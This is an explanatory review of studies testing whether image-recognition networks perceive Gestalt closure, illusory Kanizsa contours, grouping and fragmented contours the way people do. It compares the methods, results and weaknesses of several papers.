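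An illusory contour is an edge that people see where the image contains none. The best-known example is the Kanizsa triangle, which consists of three black discs, each with a wedge missing. When the gaps face one another, people see a white triangle lying on top of three whole discs. The sides of the triangle seem to run across the blank space between the discs, although the space is equally white on both sides of each edge.

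The Kanizsa triangle involves two kinds of completion. In modal completion, people see the missing edges, such as the sides of the white triangle. In amodal completion, they perceive an object, such as one of the discs, as continuing behind whatever hides it, but do not see the hidden part. Kim and colleagues, who tested the network Inception for closure, treat a broken outline as an amodal case, as if something invisible covered the gaps.

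Whether a network completes figures also bears on a dispute about whether people are born with rules for grouping what they see or learn them. The Gestalt tradition held that the rules were innate. But a child could in principle learn them by looking, because photographs of natural scenes follow many of the same rules. For example, nearby edges that line up usually belong to one object. Experience can also change how adults group what they see. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which people at first treated two small squares as separate objects, then treated them as parts of one object after brief practice with a zigzag shape that joined them.

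### Triangles and their fragments

Kim and colleagues made 992 simple pictures of three kinds: complete triangles, aligned fragments (three corners in their proper places) and disordered fragments (the same corners, each rotated in place). They chose simple figures partly because nothing like them appears in the ImageNet photographs, so the network could not have learned them directly.

All the pictures varied in background (black or white), position (centred or shifted by eight pixels) and rotation of the whole figure (eight angles from 0 to 105 degrees), giving 32 complete triangles. In the fragmented versions, the lines running from each corner also came in six lengths, from 3 to 29 pixels, so the gaps took up between 95 and 50 per cent of each side. This gives 192 aligned pictures. Each of these had four disordered versions, with the corners turned by 72, 144, 216 or 288 degrees, for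 a total of 768 disordered pictures.

The researchers then formed 768 triples, each with one picture of every kind. The two fragmented figures in a triple had the same rotation and position, and the complete triangle differed from both, to rule out an effect of pixel overlap. The score for a triple, with similarity measured as the cosine between embeddings, is

closure = similarity(aligned, complete) − similarity(disordered, complete).

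Suppose the complete triangle has a similarity of 0.90 to the aligned corners and 0.75 to the disordered ones. The closure score is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. A score of zero means the arrangement of the corners does not affect the similarity. The highest possible score is 1, which occurs when the network gives the aligned corners the same embedding as the complete triangle and the disordered corners an embedding at right angles to it. The score depends only on the difference, so similarities of 0.40 and 0.25 would also give 0.15, even though the network would then represent the aligned corners quite differently from the complete triangle.

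To learn what a real effect should look like, Kim and colleagues ran the sanity check on two networks trained for the purpose. The network trained to put complete and aligned figures in the same class had a positive score, as expected. Surprisingly, its score also rose steadily with edge length, even though training had rewarded it for ignoring length. The network trained only to tell black backgrounds from white ones scored zero at every length. Human closure also gets stronger as the gaps get smaller, so Kim and colleagues looked for a score that rises with edge length, not just one above zero.

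### Training, labels and architecture

Inception, trained in the usual way on ImageNet, showed this rising pattern. Kim and colleagues then changed one thing at a time to find out what caused it.

The researchers first replaced the photographs with white noise images, in which every pixel has a random value. They assigned 1.2 million of these images to 1,001 arbitrary classes, and a network as large as Inception can memorise these assignments. The trained network's closure score was zero at every edge length, so learning to classify a large set of images is not enough to produce the closure effect.

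Kim and colleagues considered white noise a weak comparison because even its simplest statistics are unlike those of photographs. They therefore also trained a network on photographs whose pixels had been rearranged. These pictures contain all the original pixel values, but pixels that were neighbours are now far apart, and a convolutional network relies on neighbouring pixels to detect edges and corners. The network trained on them showed no closure effect either.

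An untrained Inception with random weights showed a closure effect that was weaker than the trained network's but clearly above zero, so the convolutional design provides some of the effect without training. Training on photographs strengthened it. The closure score peaked after about 20 passes through the training set, a sixth of the training that the network needed to reach its best accuracy.

Correct labels also contributed to the closure effect. When Inception was trained with the labels randomly reassigned among the photographs, it could still memorise each photograph's label, but the labels gave no information about which photographs belonged together. The effect was again weaker than normal but above zero. Kim and colleagues suggest that a network must learn some of the structure of photographs just to compress them into 2,048 numbers, and that correct labels then push it towards features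 that distinguish real objects.

The statistical tests behind these comparisons treat triples of pictures, not networks, as the sample, so they do not show how much the result would vary between training runs. Kim and colleagues partly addressed this by training 8 to 10 copies of a much smaller convolutional network, each from different starting weights, on only three ImageNet categories. They found the same pattern of results. With only one training picture per category, however, neither the small network nor Inception showed closure.

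They also used three categories to test the effect of architecture, because a network made only of fully connected layers could not learn the full ImageNet set well enough for a fair comparison. When the two kinds of network were equally accurate on the three categories, only the convolutional one showed closure. The result held across seven repetitions.

### Closure in different layers

Closure is unlikely to appear in early convolutional layers, whose units each cover only a small patch of the picture. In the small network, closure appeared only in the next-to-last layer, where each unit receives information from the whole picture.

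Kim and colleagues examined the last 11 of Inception's 16 main layers. All of them showed closure, but the effect was weaker in the earlier of these layers, strongest in the middle ones, and fell slightly towards the output. The researchers suspect that the last layers discard details of shape that are not needed to choose a label.

Some neurons in the early visual areas of monkeys respond to illusory contours. Kim and colleagues suggest that these responses may depend on signals fed back from later areas, which a feed-forward network does not have, or that they may not cause the perception.

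### Whether photographs are enough

Kim and colleagues conclude that people may not need inborn Gestalt rules, because a single principle, adaptation to the statistics of the environment, might be enough. Their controls support part of this conclusion. The closure effect was weak in the untrained network, much stronger after training on pictures with normal spatial structure, and absent after training on pictures without that structure.

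But the controls also show that photographs alone were not enough. The fully connected network learned from photographs of the same three categories and showed no closure, whereas an untrained convolutional network showed some. Kim and colleagues accordingly describe closure as the joint product of architecture and learning. A convolutional architecture builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that the same pattern can appear anywhere. The experiment therefore suggests that an inborn rule for closure is unnecessary, but not that closure can develop without any inborn structure.

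The closure score may also reflect visual similarity rather than completion. At the longest edge length, half of each side is present, so a network may represent the figure as similar to a triangle without filling in any gaps. The comparison with disordered corners shows that the arrangement matters, but not that the network represents the missing pieces of line. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not reproduce how people behave in any particular closure experiment, though they think it could easily be extended to do so. For example, they suggest a unit that detects complete triangles and triggers a response when it has accumulated enough activation. It would respond sooner to aligned corners than to disordered ones, as people do.

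### Fat and thin figures

In *Deep Convolutional Networks do not Perceive Illusory Contours*, Baker, Erlikhman and colleagues (2018) tested more directly whether networks fill in the missing pieces of line. They used a version of the Kanizsa figure with four discs instead of three, so that people see a rectangle. If the discs are turned slightly, the upright sides of the rectangle seem to bulge outwards ("fat") or curve inwards ("thin"). A person can tell the two apart by the illusory sides or, with more effort, by the angle of each disc. The experiment tested whether a network uses the sides.

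The network was AlexNet, already trained on ImageNet. Baker and colleagues replaced its final layer of 1,000 units with a single unit that classified each picture as "fat" or "thin", and trained only the connections to that unit. The 22,000 training pictures all had real curved lines between the discs. Training therefore favoured using the space between the discs, which always contained useful information. The network misclassified 2.7 per cent of new pictures of the same kind.

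It also learned to classify figures without the lines, so a test of accuracy alone would have suggested that it works much as people do. To find out which parts of the picture it was using, Baker and colleagues borrowed a method from human experiments called the classification image. The experimenter adds random noise to a picture, so that each pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, and records the answer. Over many trials, the noise will sometimes happen to make a "thin" figure look slightly fatter. If a pixel affects the decision, its noise will differ on average between trials with the answer "fat" and trials with the answer "thin". If it has no effect, the averages will be about equal. The calculation is

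classification image = (N_ff + N_tf) − (N_tt + N_ft),

where N is the average noise over a group of trials. The first letter gives the figure shown (f for fat, t for thin) and the second gives the answer. N_tf, for example, is the average noise on trials where the figure was thin and the network answered "fat". Values far from zero mark the pixels that influenced the answer.

The method needs both right and wrong answers, so Baker and colleagues made the figures fainter until the network was right about 75 per cent of the time. They then ran 100,000 trials with each type of figure. Because the network answered "fat" too often, they also correlated the noise at each pixel with the strength of the network's response. The two calculations gave very similar maps.

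Baker and colleagues first checked the method on plain wire outlines, where only the curved sides could contain useful information, and the sides appeared in the map as expected. With real lines between the discs, the map showed that the network used both the lines and the discs. When they removed the lines, only the discs appeared. The empty space between them had no visible influence, although the network had learned from pictures with lines there.

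People's results look different, because noise in the empty space between the discs affected their answers in an earlier experiment by Gold and colleagues (2000). They apparently treated noise along the illusory side as part of that side.

Baker and colleagues mention two weaknesses in the comparison. Their method assumes that the effects of individual pixels simply add up, which is not true of a deep network, although preliminary analyses without that assumption gave similar results. People also saw each picture for only 500 milliseconds, and with more time they might have switched to judging the angle of each disc. The researchers think this unlikely because the illusion is strong and judging the discs takes more effort. The study also tested only one network, which was an old one.

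Baker and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. First, the training photographs rarely showed objects partly hidden behind others, so AlexNet had little need to complete anything. Another network, VGG-19, gave "lion" a probability of 0.777 for a picture of a lion behind thin bars. When the researchers added four wider bars, the probability fell to 0.002 and "lion" dropped to 75th place. Second, AlexNet has no feedback connections through which later layers could fill in gaps for earlier ones. But Baker and colleagues note that researchers generally consider human contour completion a feed-forward process, so needing feedback would be another difference from people. Specialists disagree about this, and some later work on networks assumes that closure in the brain depends on feedback.

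### How the two findings fit together

Kim and colleagues respond that the two results do not conflict, because Baker and colleagues studied modal completion, whereas their own work concerns amodal completion. This defence is weaker if the two kinds of completion share a mechanism in people, as Baker and colleagues believe, because a network with only one kind would then still differ from human vision.

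Kim and colleagues also reply that the classification image is a clever way to infer what happens inside a system that nobody can open up, but that researchers can examine a network's internal representations directly, without training it to do a new task. They argue that if aligned corners are no closer to a complete triangle in these representations than disordered ones, no readout could produce behaviour that looks like closure.

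But cosine similarity over the whole embedding weights all units equally, so closure encoded in a small group of units might barely affect the score. A decoder could still detect closure from those units. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence against closure than Kim and colleagues suggest.

They also measured something different from what Baker and colleagues measured. A network can represent three aligned corners as similar to a triangle without representing a line between them, which is the simplest way to reconcile the two studies.

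### Training networks on Kanizsa triangles

Ehrensperger, Stabinger and Rodríguez Sánchez (2019), in *Evaluating CNNs on the Gestalt Principle of Closure*, trained networks to tell correct Kanizsa triangles from faulty ones. The faulty figures had one or more rotated discs, one missing wedge with a changed angle, or one disc out of place. The researchers made 50,000 pictures for each kind of fault, half of them showing correct triangles.

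A network can detect a rotated disc or a wrong angle by checking each disc separately and comparing the results. To detect a moved disc, it has to take the positions of the discs into account, which seems to have been harder to learn. AlexNet needed 6 passes through the training pictures to reach 95 per cent accuracy on rotated discs, 12 on wrong angles and 27 on moved discs. GoogLeNet (in this study a later version, Inception V3) needed 5, 6 and 188 passes. These numbers are from the best of several attempts.

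The researchers then tested each network on faults it had not learned. The table shows the percentage of errors, where 50 per cent is chance.

| Network and training fault | Moved disc | Wrong angle | Rotated disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, moved disc | 0.7 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| AlexNet, wrong angle | 48.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| AlexNet, rotated disc | 50 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| GoogLeNet, moved disc | 0.7 | 1.4 | 14.5 |
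| GoogLeNet, wrong angle | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, rotated disc | 50 | 1 | 0.1 |

Networks that had learned about angles or rotations could not detect a moved disc at all, whereas networks that had learned about moved discs detected the other faults quite well. Ehrensperger and colleagues conclude that the networks trained on moved discs used closure. A simpler explanation is that they had learned to check whether the straight edges of neighbouring discs line up, which would reveal all three faults without completing a triangle. The experiment shows that these architectures can learn to use the arrangement of distant parts when a task requires it, but it provides little evidence about what they do after ordinary training on photographs.

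### Nine networks and four tests

Earlier findings on whether networks complete broken figures seemed to depend on the method. Some researchers had measured accuracy on incomplete figures, others had measured similarity between embeddings, and most had tested only one or two networks. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues therefore ran several tests on nine convolutional networks in *Finding Closure* (2024). All nine had been trained on photographs and were tested without changes.

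They began by repeating Kim and colleagues' experiment with larger pictures. At the original size, the border would have cut off part of some disordered corners. This affected only disordered figures, mainly those with long edges, where the closure effect is largest. The missing part of the line alone may make a disordered figure less similar to a complete triangle. Inception V3 still showed the effect when the figures had enough space around them, so the border cannot explain all of it.

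VGG16, EfficientNet B0, SqueezeNet V1.1 and ShuffleNet V2 also showed a clear effect. In all five networks with a clear effect, the closure score rose by more than 0.003 for each extra pixel of edge length, or by about 0.08 between the shortest edges and the longest. For AlexNet and DenseNet-121, the increase was statistically significant but tiny, at about 0.01 and 0.02 over the same range. ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3 showed no effect. All nine networks were trained on photographs, so training on natural images does not reliably produce closure by this measure, even in convolutional networks.

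Zhang and colleagues then replaced the corners with Kanizsa discs and compared valid and invalid Kanizsa triangles with a complete triangle. The effect was negligible. Scores rose with edge length in six networks, but the largest increase, in EfficientNet B0, was only 0.001 per pixel. The researchers warn that the test may not be sensitive enough. The black discs take up a lot of space and are the same in valid and invalid figures, so they may hide the effect of an illusory triangle. The discs also made it harder to rule out overlap between the pictures.

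The other two tests used squares and measured the configural effect instead. This effect is positive if adding the same fragments to two figures makes them easier to tell apart. The table gives the results for all four tests.

| Network | Triangle corners | Kanizsa triangles | Square corners | Kanizsa squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | clear | weak | yes | yes |
| DenseNet-121 | weak | weak | yes | yes |
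| EfficientNet B0 | clear | weak | yes | no |
| ShuffleNet V2 | clear | weak | yes | no |
| Inception V3 | clear | none | yes | no |
| SqueezeNet V1.1 | clear | weak | no | no |
| AlexNet | weak | none | yes | yes |
| ResNet-50 | none | none | yes | yes |
| MobileNet V3 | none | weak | yes | yes |

Networks complete broken figures only when enough of the figure is present. With short edges, nearly all the networks had negative scores on the squares, meaning the added fragments made the two figures harder to tell apart.

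Zhang and colleagues conclude that VGG16 and DenseNet-121 show closure and that the other networks give variable results. This conclusion is based more on the consistency of the effects than on their strength. VGG16 and DenseNet-121 were the only networks with some effect in all four tests, but DenseNet-121 was weak in both triangle tests, and VGG16's average score on the Kanizsa squares never rose above 0.034, compared with 0.321 for MobileNet V3.

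The measures also contradict each other. ResNet-50 and MobileNet V3 showed no closure effect with triangle corners but some of the strongest effects with square corners, whereas SqueezeNet V1.1 did the reverse. One possible reason is that the triangle test compares fragments with a whole figure, while the square test compares one arrangement of fragments with another. The triangle test also uses cosine distance and the square test Euclidean distance, so overall activation strength affects only the square results. For a third of the networks, a researcher who ran only one test could have reached the opposite conclusion from one who ran only the other.

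On both measures, line fragments produced more closure than Kanizsa discs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may be better at amodal completion than at modal completion. This fits the earlier results, in which Kim and colleagues found an effect for corners and Baker and colleagues found none for illusory edges. The discs could also simply interfere with closure, since classifiers learn to use everything in the picture to choose a label.

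Brain-Score is a benchmark that rates how well a network's activations match recordings from the visual system. The five networks that passed the Kanizsa square test also have the five highest Brain-Score ratings for the first visual area of the cortex. But the lowest rating among those five is 0.497, and the highest among the other four is 0.496. With only nine networks and such a narrow gap, the pattern justifies little more than further tests.

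### Reconstructing the illusory shape

Later studies have tried to make a network's completed figure visible. Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks Trained with Object Recognition*, recorded a network's activations for a figure with illusory contours. A program then adjusted another picture until it produced similar activations, while constraining the pixels where the figure's discs were. If the network represented only the discs, the space between them should have stayed blank. In several convolutional networks trained to recognise objects, matching the early layers' activations made an illusory shape visible in the adjusted picture. No such shape appeared with untrained networks or control images.

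The apparent contradiction with Baker and colleagues may arise because a layer can contain information that the network does not use for a particular decision. The finding is harder to reconcile with the layer results of Kim and colleagues, whose effect was weaker in earlier layers. However, the two studies used different figures, and an edge between two discs may need a smaller field of input than a whole triangle does. The evidence is still preliminary because it comes from a conference abstract that gives no numbers for the strength of the effect or for how many networks were tested.

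Baker and colleagues suggested that AlexNet failed because it lacks feedback connections, and networks with those connections have also produced illusory contours. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, cite two examples, a network trained to predict video and one in which later layers predict the activity of earlier ones. If the reconstructions from ordinary convolutional networks hold up, however, feedback isn't necessary for the effect.

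### Transformers trained to fill in missing patches

Most of the work on vision transformers has used masked autoencoders, networks that learn by filling in missing patches of photographs. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, showed one of these a Kanizsa triangle. They reduced the activations at each position in the picture to the three patterns that varied most and displayed these as colours. In some parts of the network, the illusory triangle had a different colour from the background when the discs were aligned, but not when they were misaligned.

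The evidence is a few pictures from selected parts of the network, with no count of how often the effect occurred, so it shows only that the triangle can appear in such a network. The same paper has firmer evidence that the training task matters. In a separate test, networks had to pick the intact photograph out of three images, where the other two had the same local texture but a scrambled layout. Masked autoencoders did much better than networks trained on labels, and further training on labels made the autoencoders considerably worse. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' suspicion that learning to classify makes a network discard information about shape.

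Li and colleagues (2026) had a masked autoencoder draw the missing part of a figure. They hid the gaps between the discs of Kanizsa squares and compared the edges the network drew with the edges the discs implied. They also trained one copy of the trained network further on 100,000 photographs and another on "texforms" of the same photographs, which keep much of the texture and some coarse form but break up the objects. This is a subtler control than shuffling the pixels, because texforms preserve local patterns and lose mainly the large-scale structure.

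The researchers scored the results on 20 figures with straight, bulging or inward-curving sides. The score, F1, combines the proportion of the expected edge that the network drew with the proportion of its drawn edges that belonged there, and a perfect score is 1. The copy trained on photographs averaged 0.516 and the copy trained on texforms averaged 0.263. The difference was greatest for curved sides. On one strongly bulging figure, the photograph-trained copy drew the whole expected edge and the texform-trained copy drew 31 per cent of it, but both drew all the straight edges on a matching square.

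Another test gave the network a cross with one arm hidden, which could be completed in two ways. Continuing the nearby edges would give a straight side, while making the figure symmetrical would restore the arm. The researchers measured the error between the network's drawing and each completion, so a lower number means a closer match.

| Training | Error against straight side | Error against restored arm |
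|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| Further training on photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Further training on texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 |

The networks trained on photographs usually restored the arm, and the one trained on texforms drew a straight side. With a different shape, a circle with rounded lobes, the original network only slightly favored the symmetrical answer, and the copy trained further on photographs showed no clear preference. The network trained on texforms again favored continuing the nearby edge.

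These results support Kim and colleagues' view that closure depends on a network's training data, and identify large-scale structure as one part of natural photographs that matters. They do not show how closure first arises, because both copies started from a network that could already complete figures. The reported variation is between figures, not training runs, so it is unclear how much the results would differ in another run.

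A network can complete a line without preferring closed figures. Li and colleagues hid one section of an irregular outline and cut 0 to 12 gaps elsewhere in it. The network still drew the hidden section when the outline had many gaps, and its drawings did not get steadily weaker as the number of gaps grew. This suggests that it was mostly continuing the lines on either side of the hidden section, although in other displays, turning distant line segments did change what it drew.

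A masked autoencoder also has an advantage over the networks in the earlier studies, because it was trained to fill in missing patches. The hidden patches mark where the image is incomplete, which makes the task more like amodal completion, in which an object continues behind a cover. In a Kanizsa triangle, nothing marks the space between the discs as missing. It is in full view and empty, but people still see an edge there.

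## Grouping and the separation of figure from ground

Closure is one of more than a hundred grouping rules that psychologists have proposed over the past century. Many of the others apply to displays with no gaps to fill, where people only have to group the parts. Under proximity, people group elements that are close together, so a row of dots with uneven spacing looks like several clusters. Under linearity, dots on a straight line look like one unit. Continuity extends this to curves. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, describe continuity as the assumption that elements forming a continuous curve probably belong to the same object or contour.

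Convexity also helps people separate figure from ground. When two regions share an edge, people usually see it as the outline of one region, the figure, while the other region, the ground, seems to continue behind it. In the drawing of a vase between two faces, the edge can belong to either the vase or the faces. People are more likely to see a region as the figure if it is convex, meaning that it bulges outwards.

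### The odd one in four

The early Gestalt psychologists mostly relied on demonstrations, in which readers could look at a picture and agree that it fell into groups. In the 1970s, James Pomerantz and colleagues measured grouping by its effect on response speed. A participant sees four figures in a two-by-two grid, three of them identical, and has to point out the odd one as quickly as possible.

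In the base version of the task, the figures might be four diagonal lines, one of which leans the other way. The experimenter then adds the same right-angled corner to all four. The corner cannot help by itself because it is the same everywhere. But it forms a closed triangle with one kind of diagonal and an open, arrow-like figure with the other, and people find the odd one much faster. The measure, called the configural effect, is

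configural effect = reaction time (base) − reaction time (with added element).

Pomerantz attributed positive effects to emergent features, which are properties that an arrangement has but none of its parts do, such as being closed. Added elements usually slow people down, because they make the figures more cluttered and more alike. A positive effect therefore requires an emergent feature strong enough to outweigh this slowing.

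In 2011, Pomerantz and Mary Portillo used dots to study one emergent feature at a time. The two base pictures each contain a single dot, in different places. Adding a second dot at the same place in both makes them differ in the distance between the dots (proximity) or in the angle of the imaginary line joining them (orientation). With a third dot, one picture can show a straight row and the other a bent one (linearity). With the added dots, people were 0.38 seconds faster for proximity, 0.36 for linearity and 0.22 for orientation.

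### Dots and line figures in 16 networks

Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted both experiments for networks. They showed each picture separately and replaced reaction time with the Euclidean distance D between the embeddings of two pictures:

configural effect = (D_added − D_base) / (D_added + D_base).

If the base pictures are 4 units apart and the pictures with the added element are 6 units apart, the effect is 2/10 = 0.2. A positive value means the added element makes the pictures easier to tell apart.

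Twelve of the 16 networks were trained on labels: five standard convolutional networks, three convolutional networks designed to resemble the primate visual system, and four vision transformers. The other four were self-supervised: two transformers trained by a method called DINO, and the convolutional networks SimCLR and PredNet. Three networks had loops, so they were not strictly feed-forward. Every network except PredNet learned from ImageNet. PredNet learned to predict the next frame of video filmed from a car.

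Biscione and Bowers generated 500 sets of dot patterns. At the output layer, all the convolutional networks trained on labels showed positive effects for proximity and linearity, and half also showed a positive effect for orientation. The effects ranked in the same order of size as in humans. The vision transformers trained on labels responded consistently only to proximity. PredNet and the two DINO networks showed negative effects, although a control test showed they could detect a single dot.

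The second experiment used 17 sets of line figures from Pomerantz's original study. In five of these sets, the added element had made people 40 to 180 per cent faster. All the networks trained on labels showed positive effects for three of the five, but only three networks did so for all five. Almost every network also showed a positive effect for at least one of the five sets in which the added element had slowed people down most.

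Across all 17 sets, the network and human effects correlated positively in most networks, but never at the significance level that Biscione and Bowers required (p < 0.01). With so few sets, a rank correlation would have to be roughly 0.46 to reach that level, so the test could easily have missed moderate agreement. But the networks showed positive effects in sets that slow people down, which clearly differs from the human results.

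Here too, the human-like result depends on the choice of measure. It appeared with Euclidean distance, but with cosine similarity, which ignores the overall strength of activation, the effects were much weaker and some changed sign. An added element therefore often made two pictures more distinct partly by changing that overall strength. Biscione and Bowers reasonably prefer Euclidean distance because a network uses activation strength in its own calculations.

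### Whether grouping comes too late

Unexpectedly, the effects were close to zero in the early layers and mostly negative in the middle layers. If they became positive at all, they usually did so only at the output.

Many psychologists think that grouping comes before recognition and makes it possible, because the visual system has to work out which edges belong together before it can identify an object. Biscione and Bowers cite brain-imaging work that found configural effects in a shape-responsive area, which they place before the area that identifies objects. If a network shows grouping only in the layer that assigns labels, it cannot be using that grouping to prepare for recognition, so a similar effect at its output would have a different cause from the human one.

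The type of layer may matter more than its position. In most of the convolutional networks, the output layer was the only fully connected one. AlexNet has several fully connected layers and showed positive effects in the earlier ones too. VGG19 did the same for three sets of line figures, but not for the dots.

The distance measure may also hide grouping in convolutional layers. If two dots are too far apart for any unit to receive input from both, adding the second dot has zero effect on the comparison. In later layers, pooling may keep only the strongest activation in a region, so the added dot can mask the one that differs. That would produce a negative effect even if a few units encoded the relation between the dots. Using a different measure, Kim and colleagues found closure in Inception's middle layers.

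Tartaglini and Lepori found signs of earlier grouping in seven vision transformers. They used pictures of two identical blobs and trained decoders to judge, from the embeddings of two patches, whether both patches lay on the same blob. They then broke up the outlines by rotating each patch in place or moving patches around within a blob. The decoders were more accurate with intact outlines, and their accuracy rose from the early to the middle layers. The decoders also did far better than chance on the scrambled blobs, so continuity of the outline was only one of the cues. Familiarity may explain part of the apparent benefit of continuity, because the decoders were trained on intact blobs.

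Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights. Tartaglini and Lepori found heads that gave more weight to a neighbouring patch when the outline ran smoothly into it. Following a smooth outline is one part of grouping, and most of these heads were in the first four of 12 layers.

### Sensitivity to the layout of a scene

Li and colleagues (2025) were more positive about self-supervised networks. In a masked autoencoder, the dots along a curve had activations similar to those of the blank spaces between them, and squares in the same cluster had similar activations too. But this evidence, like their evidence on Kanizsa triangles, consists of a few selected pictures.

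Li and colleagues used the test with one intact photograph and two scrambled ones. It does not test any particular grouping rule, but they argue that a network must be sensitive to layout before it can group anything over long distances.

Thirty-two people also took the test. They saw the three images for 800 milliseconds and had another 1.2 seconds to choose the most different one. Several self-supervised networks scored higher than people did. However, the participants received no feedback and could use any difference they liked, so some answers counted as errors may have been reasonable responses to a vague question.

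The results by layer are almost the reverse of those for the dot patterns. In transformers trained on labels, scores were close to 100 per cent in the earlier layers and fell towards the output, whereas scores stayed high throughout in masked autoencoders. Li and colleagues conclude that training on labels makes a network discard information about layout.

The test may also be too easy for early layers. A program made both scrambled images from random pixels, using the kind of texture matching found in style transfer, and stopped after 10 steps instead of 100 to save time. The two images may therefore share flaws that give them away, whatever their layout. Low scores also call for caution, because a convolutional network trained on labels rose from 62.1 to 88.1 when the researchers changed the readout to keep only the strongest 20 per cent of activations. The information was therefore probably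 not lost when the network first scored low.

### Two dots on a photograph

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, tested grouping in photographs of everyday scenes. The 72 participants kept their eyes on a dot in the centre of the screen while another dot appeared elsewhere. One second later, the photograph appeared behind the dots, and participants pressed a button to indicate whether both dots were on the same object.

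The experiment used 255 photographs, each with four possible positions for the second dot (near or far, on the same object or a different one), for a total of 1,020 trials. The distances were the same for both answers, so participants could not work out the answer from distance alone. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so about 18 people completed each trial.

People answered correctly 90 per cent of the time and were faster when the dots were on the same object. They took longer when dots on the same object were farther apart, but distance made little difference when the dots were on different objects. They were also slower when the dots fell on differently textured parts of an object, when a dot was near an edge, or when the scene contained several objects of the same kind.

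For each of nine networks, Adeli and colleagues took the last layer's embeddings of the two patches under the dots. They trained a decoder to classify each pair as "same" or "different" on about 30,000 trials made from other photographs, and tested it on the 1,020 human trials. They trained a second decoder to predict people's average reaction times. ConvNeXt, in the table, is a modern convolutional network. ImageNet-1K is the usual ImageNet training set, and ImageNet-21K is a larger version.

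| Network | Training | Correct answers (%) | Reaction-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | DINOv3 | 91.9 | 0.83 |
| Transformer | DINOv2 | 89.0 | 0.77 |
| ConvNeXt | imitation of a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Transformer | masked autoencoder | 80.7 | 0.74 |
| Transformer | original DINO | 76.5 | 0.71 |
| Transformer | labels, ImageNet-21K | 72.2 | 0.59 |
| Transformer | labels, ImageNet-1K | 70.6 | 0.59 |
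| ConvNeXt | labels, ImageNet-21K | 67.4 | 0.56 |
| ConvNeXt | labels, ImageNet-1K | 60.0 | 0.47 |

The DINOv3 transformer did about as well as people and 21 percentage points better than a transformer trained on ImageNet-1K labels, but it had learned from far more images. The original DINO network and the masked autoencoder make a fairer comparison because neither used a large dataset. They beat the ImageNet-1K transformer by about 6 and 10 points, respectively. Much of DINOv3's lead may therefore come from its larger dataset and other improvements, not just from training without labels.

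The reaction-time score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual times, divided by a noise ceiling. To estimate the ceiling, Adeli and colleagues repeatedly split the participants into two halves and correlated the average times of one half with those of the other. The ceiling was only 0.42, because each average came from few people. DINOv3's predictions correlated with the halves at 0.348, so its score was 0.348 / 0.42 = 0.83.

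A score of 1 would mean a network predicts one half of the participants as well as the other half does, which is short of perfect prediction because both halves contain noise. By a standard statistical argument, a model that knew the true average times would correlate with each half at about √0.42 = 0.65. Measured against that ceiling, DINOv3 would score about 0.54. The networks would rank the same, but the best of them would have considerably more room for improvement.

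DINOv3 also predicted which trials would be slow within each of the four conditions, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.43. So it captured more than the general advantage for dots on the same object.

### Copying the similarity between patches

Adeli and colleagues then investigated why DINOv3 succeeded. They measured how similar the central dot's patch was to every other patch in the photograph. Their summary score is roughly the chance that a random patch on the same object is more similar to the central patch than a random patch outside it. Across the nine networks, this score correlated at 0.95 with how well each network predicted reaction times. The score needs no decoder, so the pattern does not depend on what a decoder learned. However, nine networks is a small sample, and four came from the DINO family.

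To go beyond a correlation, the researchers changed the similarities directly. They calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of patches in an image, which gives a table called a Gram matrix. (The Gram matrix used in style transfer compares features across the whole image instead of patches.) They then took four networks that had learned from labels and trained the last block of layers in each to reproduce DINOv3's table for each image while still classifying ImageNet photographs. Training one network to imitate another is called distillation.

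All four networks improved by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points on the two-dot task. The reaction-time score rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for the ImageNet-21K transformer and from 0.59 to 0.70 for the ImageNet-1K transformer. As a control, Adeli and colleagues had the same two transformers copy DINOv3's summary embedding of the whole image instead, and the scores barely changed, at 0.59 and 0.58. Accuracy on ImageNet was the same as after further training without the table.

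These results are good evidence that the pattern of similarity between patches improves the predictions, since copying something else from the same network did not help. They don't explain how DINOv3 acquired that pattern. They also don't show that people group objects by comparing patches, because the table also reflects whatever DINOv3 has learned about familiar things such as animals and vehicles.

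### Objects drawn in fragments

To recognise an object from a broken outline, people must join many separate pieces, a process psychologists call contour integration. Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues tested this in 50 people and 1,038 networks in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025). They redrew everyday objects from 12 categories as fragments placed along the contours, using between 12 and 100 per cent of the fragments that would fit. One version used short line segments and the other used round spots, which mark a position on the contour but not its direction.

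People saw each fragmented picture for 200 milliseconds. With 35 per cent of the fragments present, they were right half the time, where guessing would give about 8 per cent. Most networks that used their original ImageNet labels barely beat chance. With decoders trained on 120 fragmented images, the networks did about as well as people on the sparsest pictures, but their accuracy rose much less as fragments were added. According to the fitted curves, doubling the number of fragments adds about 20 percentage points to human accuracy, 6 to that of a network with a decoder and 3 to that of a network without one.

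The size of a network's training set best predicted its accuracy with a decoder (a correlation of 0.81). Architecture mattered little on average. Only networks trained on about 5 billion images began to approach human accuracy.

Lonnqvist and colleagues define integration bias as accuracy on line segments minus accuracy on spots. The bias was positive in people and, on average, in networks, where it increased with the size of the training set (a correlation of 0.59). They conclude that networks can learn contour integration from data, without the sideways connections that link neighbouring neurons in the brain's first visual area.

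A segment carries more information than a spot even for a system that never joins the pieces, because the segment's angle shows the local direction of the outline. A positive integration bias is therefore weaker evidence of joining than the name suggests. The researchers made new pictures for the experiment, but networks with the largest training sets may still have trained on similar drawings.

They also trained small networks directly on fragmented pictures. These networks developed an integration bias, and most had a stronger bias towards shape over texture than the network that Geirhos and colleagues had trained on repainted photographs, but they became slightly worse at recognising ordinary colour images.

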